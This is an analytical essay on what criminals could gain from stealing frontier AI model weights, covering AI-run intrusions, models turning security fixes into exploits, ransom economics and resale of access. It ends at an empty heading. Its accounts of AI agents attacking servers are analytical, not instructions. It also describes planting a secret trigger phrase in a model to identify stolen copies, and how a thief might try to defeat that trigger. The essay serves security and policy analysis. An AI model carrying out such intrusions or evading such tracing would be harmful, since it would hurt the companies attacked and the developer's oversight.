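Hacktron's *php2shell*, a post by a security firm that hunts for software flaws with AI, claims that a determined attacker with today's models could probably break into most Fortune 500 companies. Nothing close to that is happening, and Hacktron offers two explanations. One is that stolen source code and customer data are hard to turn into money, and crime carries the risk of prison. The other is that the hardest attacks need a frontier model, while most attackers can freely use only open ones. Stolen weights would be worth little to most gangs if the first explanation is right, but could be worth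 a lot if the second is. Their value differs from one kind of crime to another.

### Fraud, phishing and malware

Stolen weights would help criminals least with fraud. Open models already write fluent messages in the victim's language, and Axios reported in June that GLM-5.2 was making it easier for criminals to automate and personalise their attacks. A fraudster whose model writes slightly better still has to get the messages delivered and move the money before a bank freezes it.

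Criminals often deliver malware through networks of hacked machines, which the police can take down. Lawfare reports that an international police operation called Endgame disrupted SocGholish, a network of hacked WordPress sites that spread malware disguised as software updates. Criminals who rely on such a network lose their route to victims when it goes down, whatever model they use.

Open models are good enough for most malware too, partly because attackers need little of it. Once inside a network, they mainly use tools already on the victim's computers. The security company Bitdefender analyzed about 700,000 security incidents and found that attackers used such tools in more than four in five serious attacks. Ransomware gangs still need a program to lock files, but even the $50-a-month WormGPT 4 could write a rudimentary one.

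### Flaws that are already public

In July 2026 Sysdig described JadePuffer's first extortion attack, which an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* recounts the steps. The agent broke into a server running Langflow, a free tool for building AI agents, through a flaw made public in 2025. It then moved to a second server the owner had left open to the internet. It got into Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software, using a flaw from 2021 and a default key the owner had never changed. Finally, it encrypted and destroyed a database and the Nacos settings.

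Sysdig concluded that a language model ran the attack because the code contained chatty explanations and the agent corrected its own failures extremely fast. The hacking was unremarkable. The agent added persistence, since it costs almost nothing to have a machine try every old flaw against every neglected server, and an open model can do that. The attack may also have been unprofitable, because nobody has verified that the agent copied the data before destroying it, and a victim has little reason to pay for data that no longer exists.

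Newly fixed flaws are harder to exploit. When a software maker publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* says that scarce expertise used to limit exploit writing more than any other step. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, where it couldn't see the source code. Anthropic noted that a criminal still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

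Open models can now do some of this. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined them into an exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

Hacktron found a limit to what open models can do with a flaw called PHP2Shell. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites, and PHP2Shell lets an attacker run commands on a web server. An exploit that works on one server rarely works on another, because a server's memory layout depends on the exact version of PHP and the software around it. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for one server and asked them to adapt it to another.

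| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (restricted) | Broke in | 3 hours 28 minutes | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke in | 6 hours 10 minutes | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Worked on a local copy, failed on the target | Over 20 hours | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | Failed at the first step | Over 20 hours | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Failed at the first step | Over 18 hours | $120 |

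This is the most direct evidence that a stolen frontier model could do profitable work that free ones can't. It comes from a single target and apparently one run per model, and Moonshot's filtering of the training data put Kimi K3.1 Pro at a disadvantage. Still, a gang with a private copy of Mythos 5.1 could have spent late October adapting the exploit to one server after another at about $100 each, while rivals using free models could not.

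A stronger model wouldn't always have succeeded. Hacktron also had a Mythos model attack a public challenge server that held the key to some Bitcoin. Within two hours, the model had a complete exploit working on a near-identical copy. But so many other people were attacking the real server that it kept crashing, and the model's attack never succeeded.

### Flaws nobody else knows about

Until recently, experienced criminals didn't expect AI to find new flaws for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* describes a July 2025 study for which the security company Forescout read several underground forums. Experienced users mostly played down what the models could do, and the enthusiasm came from less experienced ones. Forescout's own tests of 50 models supported the experienced users' view. All 16 open models did poorly at both finding and exploiting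 flaws.

That is now out of date. In May 2026 Google confirmed for the first time that attackers had used an AI-written exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, according to AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026). The exploit got past two-factor login. By Google's count, attackers used an average of eleven such flaws a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, and used 22 in August. GLM-5.3 can't explain the August figure, because Zhipu didn't publish its weights until the end of that month.

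Open models can find new flaws if an expert guides them. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combine them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. They also found flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. Hacktron, which has tried open models on the hardest recent targets, says they needed constant guidance and almost never produced a reliable exploit. A stolen frontier model would therefore be more useful to a gang without a good researcher, since a gang that has one can manage with GLM-5.3. But most gangs don't need new flaws. Aurora, for example, got into its victims' networks with stolen passwords.

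### Long attacks with little supervision

A stronger model could also reduce a gang's labour by running more of each attack on its own. In September 2026 a criminal working with the 3AM ransomware group hacked a British school and then others in the same group of schools. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's account of the attack for Bitdefender, concludes that a person and an AI shared the work.

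The timing of the attacker's commands suggests that a person chose each task and a model dealt with the errors. On September 13 the attacker ran a command, ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later, altered one part of it 49 seconds after that, and 47 seconds later rewrote it completely for a different Windows tool. A person would have needed much longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Across nine retries the gap was always between 40 and 101 seconds, whereas moving on to a new task took minutes. The model also made a typical AI mistake when it contacted the school's backup software in a way that didn't match the manufacturer's instructions.

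Most of the AI's work seems to have been repetitive configuration, such as linking the schools' separate networks so that an account on one could log in to another. Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, so it doesn't know which model was used or whether the model ran locally. The attacker may have been copying and pasting commands by hand. Bitdefender found nothing new in the tools, and a good open model could probably have done the AI's part.

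Open models are less reliable than the best closed models at carrying out whole attacks. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, though in those it built its own routes through the network, controlled other machines through remote desktop sessions and repaired its scripts when they failed, according to Help Net Security. The best closed models have done far better in similar tests. One person using one of those models might be able to supervise several attacks at once. That would help a gang that is short of hackers, but it wouldn't make up for a shortage of negotiators.

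A gang can partly make up the difference by running a cheap model more often. CyberScoop reports that cheaper models given more attempts can now overtake frontier models on some hacking tasks. Say a cheap model succeeds one time in ten at $3 a try, and a frontier model succeeds six times in ten at $46. Ten tries with the cheap model cost $30 and succeed at least once 65 percent of the time. This works well when the gang tests an exploit on its own computers, but on a victim's network every failed attempt gives security staff another chance to notice.

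### The 84 percent figure

In a survey by the security company Semperis of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, 84 percent of the ransomware victims polled had experienced an attack that used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). News coverage in October linked AI to 84 percent of ransomware attacks, but the figure is a share of victims, not attacks, and nobody examined the attacks to check whether they used AI. It is therefore weak evidence that AI already matters a great deal to extortion gangs.

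Most victims have no good way of knowing whether attackers used AI. They see a convincing email or locked files, and a person could have produced either without it. Bitdefender analyzed the 3AM attack command by command and still called its conclusion about AI's role an interpretation. Even if all the victims were right, the figure would include everything from a translated email to an attack run by an AI agent, and it wouldn't show that AI had raised any criminal's income.

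### After the release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu's publication of GLM-5.3 began the closest thing to a test of what criminals would do with Mythos-class weights. Fasano and colleagues judged that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, though they said the model could help defenders too. Lambert argued that people who had warned about open models were in effect predicting substantial harm of a new kind, and that this prediction could now be tested.

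There was little to see for the first six weeks. A run of alarming news followed in mid-October, which people online named Black October. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* lists five major incidents that became public between October 16 and 23, and what attackers had done about each by the end of the month.

| Incident | Fix or block | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, two flaws in PHP | October 21 | Attempts from October 17; at least 24 firewalls taken over |
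| A flaw in Brotli, Google's compression software | October 21 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists it as exploited, with few public details |
| Four flaws in Plex Media Server, used for home video | Early August | Attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency |
| A flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers | October 21 | None reported, though attackers went after an earlier GitLab flaw |
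| Eight compromised keys at eMudhra, which issues website certificates | October 17 | None confirmed |

Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) notes that a newly disclosed flaw has not necessarily been attacked. Defenders using closed models found the best-known of these flaws, PHP2Shell. A researcher at the firm Calif found it in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, through an OpenAI programme for finding and fixing flaws, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found it independently days later with Gemini 4 Argon.

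Criminals and spies then tried to use it. Attempts rose from thousands to tens of thousands within minutes of the disclosure and soon reached the millions, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. Confirmed break-ins were much rarer. The main documented campaign took over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, two of them at an organisation linked to the US government. The campaign could as easily have been espionage as crime. The researchers who uncovered it saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

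The Plex attacks were clearly about money and needed no advanced model. The fix had been available for more than two months, and the attacks started a day after a researcher published a description of the flaws. As far as is publicly known, nobody has traced any of the Black October attacks to an open model.

Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases in attacks in October, many of them between 30 and 100 percent. Cisco handled more than twice its 2026 average. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase from the year before. Rapid7's total rose 41 percent while its number of severe incidents stayed level, which suggests most of the extra attacks it saw were minor.

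None of this isolates the effect of GLM-5.3. Closed models and the tools for running agents improved during the same months, and the publicity probably led more companies to look for intruders and call for help. It is also early, and Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, told Information Age that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. So far the evidence suggests that Mythos-class weights did not bring criminals a sudden large gain, but it can't rule out a modest one.

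### From a Firefox exploit to money

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows how much work remains after a model has done the hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch's researchers, imitating an unsophisticated hacker, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model built a page that could read files on a visitor's computer and steal saved passwords and login cookies. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26.

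Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though Epoch had spent over $100,000 on preparation and testing. Epoch paid outside providers to run the model, and none refused, so a criminal wouldn't have needed private hardware. On the most recent versions, the model also relied on a second flaw, which Epoch reported and Mozilla fixed on October 27. Epoch spent a similar amount trying to attack Chrome but failed.

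A criminal with this exploit would have to get people to visit the page, for example by buying advertisements or hacking a popular site. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an exploit that takes two days to build may work for only about five days. Most of the stolen files would be worthless, and somebody would have to pick out the accounts worth robbing and get past the banks' checks. The money would then have to go through money mules, people who let criminals use their bank accounts, before the criminal could safely spend it.

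The table follows 100,000 visitors through these steps. All the figures are invented. The second column assumes a stronger model could break into Chrome as well.

| Step | Firefox only | Firefox and Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors using the browser | 3,000 | 68,000 |
| Exploit works on half of them | 1,500 | 34,000 |
| One in 50 has an account the gang could rob | 30 | 680 |
| Accounts its mules can empty in a week, at most 100 | 30 | 100 |
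| Income at $1,000 an account | $30,000 | $100,000 |

The stronger model reaches nearly 23 times as many accounts but only about triples the gang's income, because the gang runs out of mules. The gang could recruit more, but each new mule might talk to the police. Tripling is still a large gain, and a gang could realistically hope for it from a stolen model, since researchers have used frontier models to build complete Chrome exploits.

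### What a lead in new flaws could earn

The best argument that stolen weights would be profitable is that a gang with a private supply of new software flaws could make far more than ordinary gangs do. The Cl0p ransomware group showed how in August 2025, when it used flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which large companies use to run their operations, to steal large amounts of data from several victims. Oracle didn't fix the last of those flaws until October, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025). One exploit can work against many companies because they all run the same software.

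Suppose a crew with a five-month lead finds two such flaws and uses each to steal data from 100 companies. If four companies in each group pay $500,000 each, the crew collects $4 million. After spending $1 million on the theft of the weights and about $800,000 to run even a very large model for the five months, it has $2.2 million left. All of that is gain if the crew also keeps up its usual business, but if the two campaigns take all its time, it gives up the $2 million it would have earned anyway and gains only about $200,000. Sorting the data of 200 companies and bargaining with them is a lot of work, though an open model could do much of it.

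Cryptocurrency thieves have fewer steps to get through because they don't need to negotiate or get anyone to agree to pay. On October 29, hackers stole $6 billion from the exchange Binance. The theft shows how much a single break-in can be worth, though Reuters didn't link it to any particular model. Laundering that much is hard, but breaking in is a large part of robbing an exchange, so a better model could raise the thieves' income almost directly.

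Defenders would often find the same flaws as a crew with a stolen model. Calif and Wiz found PHP2Shell within days of each other using models from different companies, and Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit it four days before the public knew it existed. But PHP's maintainers didn't release a fix until October 21, about two months after Calif's discovery, and a thief who had found the flaw in August could have used it for most of that time. Cl0p had a similar head start with a flaw in Oracle's software. A crew could probably use each flaw for a few weeks to two months, though using it on a large scale would alert the software's maker sooner.

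## What a ransom demand over model weights could bring

A gang that wants a ransom for stolen weights can threaten to publish them or, if it also controls the systems that store them, lock the developer's own copies. Locking files persuades more victims to pay than threatening to publish them does, but it would rarely work on a frontier developer.

### Locking the files

In July 2026 JadePuffer, the AI-run operation that had just wrecked a database, returned to the same Langflow server with a program called ENCFORGE. Sysdig's director of threat research describes it in *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026). ENCFORGE searches for about 180 types of file, including the common formats for model weights and training data. It encrypts only parts of each file, which is faster, and leaves a note giving the owner seven days to make contact before the gang deletes the key. The program's help text gives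 files containing customised AI models as its example of what else to encrypt, so its author clearly had companies with their own models in mind.

ENCFORGE can't steal files because it has no code for sending data over a network. Sysdig also found no website for publishing stolen files, so the gang can sell only the decryption key. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Sysdig observed a single session and didn't name the organisation or say how many files the program had locked. Nobody has shown that a victim lost a model to ENCFORGE or paid to recover one.

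Sysdig estimates that after such an attack, it would cost $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineers' time to rebuild a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that a company has trained further on its own data. A company that keeps its only copy of the model on the same machine as the training data would have to reconstruct the data before it could retrain. It might pay a ransom close to the cost of rebuilding, and more if it has several models on the same storage.

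A company with a backup only has to redo the work done since that backup. Sysdig argues that this can still mean weeks or months of training, which is plausible for a company that keeps changing its model and seldom backs it up. But Sysdig sells security software, and its claim that owners can't restore encrypted models is true only of owners without a backup.

A frontier developer is much harder to hold to ransom by locking its weights. A finished model doesn't change, so a year-old offline copy is as good as a new one. The developer also loads the weights onto servers in many data centres, and a gang would have to lock all those copies at once.

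The developer is more vulnerable to a ransom demand while it is still training a model. Suppose a training run costs $300 million and takes 100 days, or $3 million a day. If a gang destroyed every saved copy except one from ten days earlier, repeating the work would cost $30 million and delay the model by ten days. That could justify a large ransom, but the gang would need control of the training systems to destroy the copies, and a stolen copy of the weights wouldn't help it do that.

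### The most a developer would pay to stop publication

A gang that threatens to publish the weights can prove that it has them by sending a small piece, which the developer can compare with its own copy. The developer then has to weigh the ransom against the damage it expects from publication.

If the developer refuses, its expected loss is the chance of publication multiplied by the damage. If it pays, it loses the ransom and still faces some chance of publication, because the gang may break its promise. A developer that cares only about its own costs should therefore pay no more than this:

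**Highest ransom = (chance of publication if it refuses − chance of publication if it pays) × loss from publication**

In an invented example, publication would cost the developer $500 million, and the chance of it is 60 percent if the developer refuses to pay and 30 percent if it pays. The expected loss is $300 million if it refuses and $150 million, before the ransom, if it pays, so the developer should pay at most the $150 million difference. If paying lowered the chance only to 50 percent, the most it should pay would be $50 million. If the gang would publish even after being paid, the developer should pay nothing, however much damage publication would do.

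Recent cases give victims good reason to doubt that paying helps much. When police took down the LockBit ransomware group in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it promised to delete, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, also describes the theft of customer data from the software company Klue in June 2026. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group had samples of it and the names of the affected companies. The South African technology company MIP Holdings paid a gang called The Gentlemen after an attack that same month, but the gang later began listing MIP's clients on its website to extort them too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026).

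Paying a ransom makes more sense for stolen weights than for stolen medical records, because the gang only has to keep its promise until open models catch up, not for decades. If the gang doesn't release the weights for five months, the developer gets most of what it paid for, even if the gang keeps a copy. But paying wouldn't stop the gang from using the model, and any buyer or disgruntled member with another copy could publish it.

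Paying could also bring legal trouble and attract other gangs, which should lower the most the developer would pay. If paying raised the chance of another $50 million loss by 20 percentage points, that maximum should fall by $10 million.

### What publication would cost

The two best-known leaks of model weights did their owners little visible harm. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan. Meta tried to get copies taken down but continued to share the models with researchers. That June, two US senators wrote to complain about the leak. The next month Meta released the successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use for free.

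In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and didn't demand that they remove the model. A month later Mistral began selling a better model, Mistral Large, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. In June 2024 investors valued Mistral at nearly €6 billion, about three times its valuation the previous December.

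These cases probably understate what a frontier developer would lose today if its best-selling model became free for anyone to download. Meta wasn't selling LLaMA, and Mistral had already moved on from the model that leaked. No gang demanded a ransom over either.

The $500 million loss in the example would be large but conceivable. Suppose the stolen model brings in $1 billion a month, two-fifths of what Anthropic was earning from all its products in April. If the developer had to cut its price by 10 percent for five months to keep its customers, it would lose $500 million. If it kept its price and lost 5 percent of the model's sales over the same period, it would lose $250 million in revenue, and somewhat less in profit because serving fewer customers would reduce its expenses.

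Most customers would probably stay with the developer. A large company that used pirated weights would take a legal risk and need expensive servers to run them. Reputable hosting companies wouldn't offer the model. Some customers in countries with weak enforcement would switch, but many of them can already use cheap open models.

Other losses could last longer. Rivals could study the model's design, and criminals could use the weights to look for jailbreaks in private, then try them on the developer's paid service. The developer would also have to pay for an investigation and explain the theft to its investors, though it would have to do much of this even if the gang never published the weights.

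Publishing the weights does less damage as open models improve. The table assumes that publication costs $100 million for each month left before open models catch up, and it uses the same invented probabilities as before.

| Months until open models catch up | Loss from publication | Highest ransom if paying cuts the chance from 60% to 30% | Highest ransom if paying cuts it from 60% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
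| 5 | $500 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $30 million | $10 million |

A developer can therefore gain by negotiating slowly. In the third column of the table, a month's delay is worth $30 million to the developer, as long as the gang doesn't lose patience. The gang can set a deadline, but it earns nothing by publishing the weights when the deadline passes.

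Hackers stole code from the monitoring software company Grafana Labs and demanded money not to release it, but the code was already open source. Grafana refused, citing the FBI's advice against paying, according to The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code*. A developer whose stolen model is no better than the open model GLM-5.3 would have almost as little reason to pay.

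### When publication would endanger the public

If the stolen model is unusually good at hacking, most of the harm from publishing it would fall on people other than the developer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publication would cost the public $5 billion. If paying the ransom lowers the chance of publication by 30 percentage points, it prevents an expected $1.5 billion of harm to others, ten times the $150 million the developer would pay at most to protect itself. If the developer expected lawsuits to cost it a tenth of the public's losses, that maximum would double to $300 million.

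A government might therefore be tempted to let the developer pay, or even to help, but it would also have strong reasons to stop the payment. Every gang would learn that stealing a dangerous model can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, and the gang that was paid would still have the model. US law also forbids payments to people and groups under sanctions, and a developer often can't tell who is behind a gang.

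Threatening the public also makes the police try harder. ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and extorts the owners, hacked an FBI recruitment website in late September 2026 and threatened to publish employees' records. The FBI responded unusually quickly, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026). By October 3 Jordanian authorities had reportedly detained the group's alleged leader. Within another week the FBI arrested a Canadian security executive who had worked as a ransom negotiator. Prosecutors charged the executive with extortion. A gang holding a dangerous model could expect at least as much attention from police and intelligence agencies.

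The threat to the public also ends when open models catch up, so the gang would need to have weights from a new model and make its demand quickly.

### How often victims pay, and how much

Most victims of extortion now refuse to pay, and those whose only loss is the privacy of their data are the least likely to pay. Coveware reported that 15 percent of its clients in such cases paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that this rate rose slightly in the third quarter, when nearly 80 percent of all the incidents the company handled ended without a payment. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that 28 percent of ransomware victims paid in 2025.

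Victims pay much more often when they can't use their files. Sophos (2026) found that 48 percent of organisations with encrypted data paid. Among large companies the median payment was $1.54 million, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026). Coveware counts its own clients while Sophos surveys companies, but the gap between their payment rates is too large for that to explain all of it. A gang with stolen weights has to rely on the weaker threat of leaking them.

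The Cl0p gang's campaigns show how far that threat has weakened. In each campaign, Cl0p used a flaw in file-transfer software to steal data from many companies at once.

| Software and year | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | Close to 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | About 2.5% of more than 2,000 |
| Cleo, 2024 | None |

Coveware (2026) estimated the figure for the Accellion campaign, which it thinks earned Cl0p tens of millions of dollars. Coveware's parent company, Veeam, published the other three figures. The hypothetical crew in the previous section got 4 percent of its victims to pay, a higher rate than Cl0p achieved in either of the last two campaigns.

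Data theft can still bring in a lot of money when the data is sensitive. The Silent Ransom Group stole confidential legal records from prominent law firms and received a few very large payments, which raised Coveware's average ransom payment to $1.88 million in the second quarter. The median that quarter was $150,000. In the third quarter the average was $1.03 million and the median $400,000. These averages include encryption cases as well as data theft. The FBI says ShinyHunters had extorted more than $70 million in 2026 by October, though from many victims.

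Some of the law firms paid to keep the thefts secret, but somebody leaked the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats, which identified several victims that had paid. An AI developer that paid quietly would run the same risk and, if exposed, would have to explain both the theft and the ransom.

Very large demands often bring in nothing. The train manufacturer Stadler Rail refused to pay $12.3 million in July. The Berlin state government also refused, and the attackers published about 5.8 terabytes of its data. The dairy company Fairlife, a Coca-Cola subsidiary, reportedly faced a $15 million demand, and its data later appeared online, which suggests it didn't pay either.

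The gang's expected profit depends heavily on the payment rate. In the earlier example, a successful theft cost $1.2 million on average once failed attempts were included. At a payment rate of 15 percent, the gang would need to demand $8 million to break even. That is nearly eight times Coveware's latest average but well below the $50 million that the developer in the example could reasonably pay. A ransom of $10 million would give the gang an expected profit of $300,000, and a ransom of $50 million would give it $6.3 million, far more than it could expect from running the model in the earlier examples.

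Coveware's 15 percent figure may not apply to AI developers, since half the victims it saw that quarter had 750 employees or fewer. A frontier developer has more money, but it also has better lawyers, gets more attention from governments and has more to fear from a reputation for paying.

### Demands on AI companies in 2026

In the known extortion attempts against AI companies, the gangs have mostly offered source code and business records. Lapsus$, a group known for stealing login details, claimed in April to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, a start-up that hires specialists to help train AI models. The group said the data included source code and database records. It published samples that seemed to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Fortune (2026).

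When TeamPCP put Mistral's code up for sale for $25,000 in May, it invited Mistral to buy the files and promised to sell to only one buyer, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The price was low for code that TeamPCP said Mistral used to train and run its models. Mistral traced its part in the wider software attack to one developer's device and closed the investigation within days, according to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026). The same files apparently went on sale again in September, so paying in May would not have secured exclusive ownership.

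The clearest demand for money over AI models followed an attack on Novo Nordisk, the maker of Wegovy. In June a gang called FulcrumSec said it had stolen 1.3 terabytes from the company, including unpublished drug programmes and private AI models for drug discovery. The gang used AI agents to analyse the models and claimed that the stolen material could save a competitor three to five years of work. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that its opening demand was $25 million. The models were only part of what was stolen, so the demand doesn't show what the gang thought they were worth. FulcrumSec had a stronger case for payment than a thief of general-purpose weights would, because no open model is likely to replace years of private drug research within a few months.

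Criminals seem to have obtained model weights from Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies. Fireworks suffered two breaches in October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the first on a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The Russian business site Inc. Russia reported that Fireworks listed model weights and datasets among the exposed data in a notice on November 9. Because Fireworks works with open models, the weights were probably customers' own versions of them, worth far less than a frontier model but possibly valuable to the customers.

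Fireworks hired Unit 42 to investigate, revoked stolen credentials and notified affected customers. It also went to the police after the first breach, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). No ransom demand has become public. Fireworks thinks the attackers wanted money and may have planned to sell access to the language models they had broken into, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*.

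## What selling stolen weights, or access to them, could bring

If the attackers at Fireworks did plan to sell access to its models, they would have joined an established trade. Criminals already pay for chatbots without refusals and for stolen accounts on commercial services. A gang with stolen frontier weights could run the model and charge others to use it, or sell the files.

### Running the model as a paid service

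A criminal service has to attract enough customers to pay for its server:

**Subscribers needed = monthly cost of the server ÷ monthly price per subscriber**

The original WormGPT cost €60 to €100 a month. If a euro is worth about a dollar, a seller charging that much would need 230 to 384 subscribers to cover a server that costs $23,000 a month at late-2024 chip prices. The table adds the 2026 costs for models of three sizes, and a price of $300 a month, which the criminal service Xanthorox charges.

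| Server | Monthly cost | Subscribers at $60 | At $100 | At $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H200 chips at 2024 prices | $23,000 | 384 | 230 | 77 |
| For a model of 1.5 trillion parameters | $27,000 | 450 | 270 | 90 |
| For a model the size of Kimi K3 | $54,000 | 900 | 540 | 180 |
| For a model of 9.7 trillion parameters | $161,000 | 2,684 | 1,610 | 537 |

The best count of paying customers comes from the leaked source code of a service sold as WormGPT, which the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied. The service had more than 4,000 registered users, but only about 200 had paid, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. Morais gave the same number for the original WormGPT in 2023. At $100 each, 200 subscribers bring in $20,000 a month, which wouldn't cover the cheapest server in the table.

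Other figures are larger but less precise. The security company Group-IB counted at least three sellers of criminal chatbots, with over 1,000 users in all. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) reports that in February 2026 somebody posted what they said was the user database of wormgpt.ai, listing over 19,000 people. If one in 20 had paid, as in the leaked service, wormgpt.ai would have had about 950 customers, just enough to cover the cost of running a model of K3's size with each paying $60 a month. Telegram followings are a poor measure of sales, since the original WormGPT's channel had 5,000 subscribers soon after its launch, according to SOCRadar, or 25 times the number who paid.

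A service with a real frontier model could charge more. Oleg Skulkin of the security company BI.ZONE told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that premium subscriptions to criminal chatbots cost $200 to $350 a month and the most expensive cost $1,000. If 200 customers paid $300 a month, they would bring in $60,000, leaving the gang $6,000 after paying for a server for a K3-sized model. But these are advertised prices, and nobody has shown how many people pay them.

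The gang would also have to convince customers that its model was real, in a market full of fakes. Xanthorox claims to run an uncensored model on its own hardware, but Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found strong evidence that it passes requests to commercial models such as Google's. The day after the original WormGPT closed, someone was offering a replacement called Evil-GPT for $10. When SOCRadar bought access to a current WormGPT, it got ransomware that hardly worked and a keylogger that anyone could find online. Skulkin says most customers are beginners who want to avoid jailbreaking a model or running one themselves. Few of them could recognise a frontier model, and most don't need one.

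### Customers who would need the model

Experienced hackers would notice the difference between a stolen frontier model and an open one, but they use far more tokens than people who write phishing emails. A B300 server at full capacity could run about 1,230 of AISI's simulated attacks a month. If 540 subscribers paying $100 each shared it, each would get 2.3 attempts, at about $44 an attempt. With a stolen Claude account, an attempt would cost $2.55 at the steepest discount. A flat subscription therefore works best for phishers, but an open model is good enough for them.

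The gang wouldn't gain much by charging per token. Its own costs would be about 44 cents per million tokens even with the server always busy. A reseller called CloseRouter advertised commercial and open models for around ten cents, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). The article also describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool whose seller doesn't run a model. The buyer enters stolen API keys, sets a spending limit and gives the tool a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the computing.

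Skilled criminals also seem to be losing interest in hosted criminal chatbots. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of open models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, while mentions of branded chatbots such as WormGPT fell 8.7 percent.

The gang could cut its costs by running the model on hacked servers. LB.ua reports that Google's threat analysts have seen criminal and state-linked groups install their own models on companies' cloud servers. But paying customers would lose the service every time a server's owner noticed the model and removed it.

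On the open market, the gang would have to compete with the developer as well. Banerjee argues that a thief couldn't match the developer's prices, and the cost figures support this: a very large company could run a K3-sized model for about 11 cents per million tokens, a quarter of the gang's cost. The gang might undercut the developer's official price for a while, since an attempt with Claude Opus costs $85. But the developer could lower its price, and the gang's service would still cost more than stolen accounts.

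The exception is a withheld model. Banerjee expects the developer to put its best model on sale to undercut the thief, but a developer that had withheld the model because it was dangerous might refuse. The gang would then have little competition until open models caught up. At an invented price of $500 an attempt, 108 attempts a month would pay for the $54,000 server. That is plausible, since Mythos 5.1 needed only $100 of computing to break into a server that three open models couldn't.

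### Recognising a stolen model

Selling access to a stolen model also gives its developer a chance to identify it. The developer could set up the secret phrase described earlier, which Banerjee suggested, by training the model on examples that pair the phrase with a fixed reply, such as a particular 12-digit number. Ordinary users would never type the phrase. When a suspicious service appeared, the developer could subscribe, enter the phrase and look for the number. An unrelated model would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing it.

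A match might only mean that the service was passing requests to the developer's own servers, as keanu's chatbot did with Grok. The developer could search its own logs for the phrase, and if it wasn't there, the service must be running a copy.

The thief doesn't know the phrase, so it can't easily train the model to stop giving the reply. It could block strange messages and long numbers, but a developer could plant several triggers that look like normal questions. The thief would be safest selling only to people it trusts, but that would exclude most of the subscribers it needs. Even a successful trigger wouldn't reveal who was running the copy.

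### Who would buy the files

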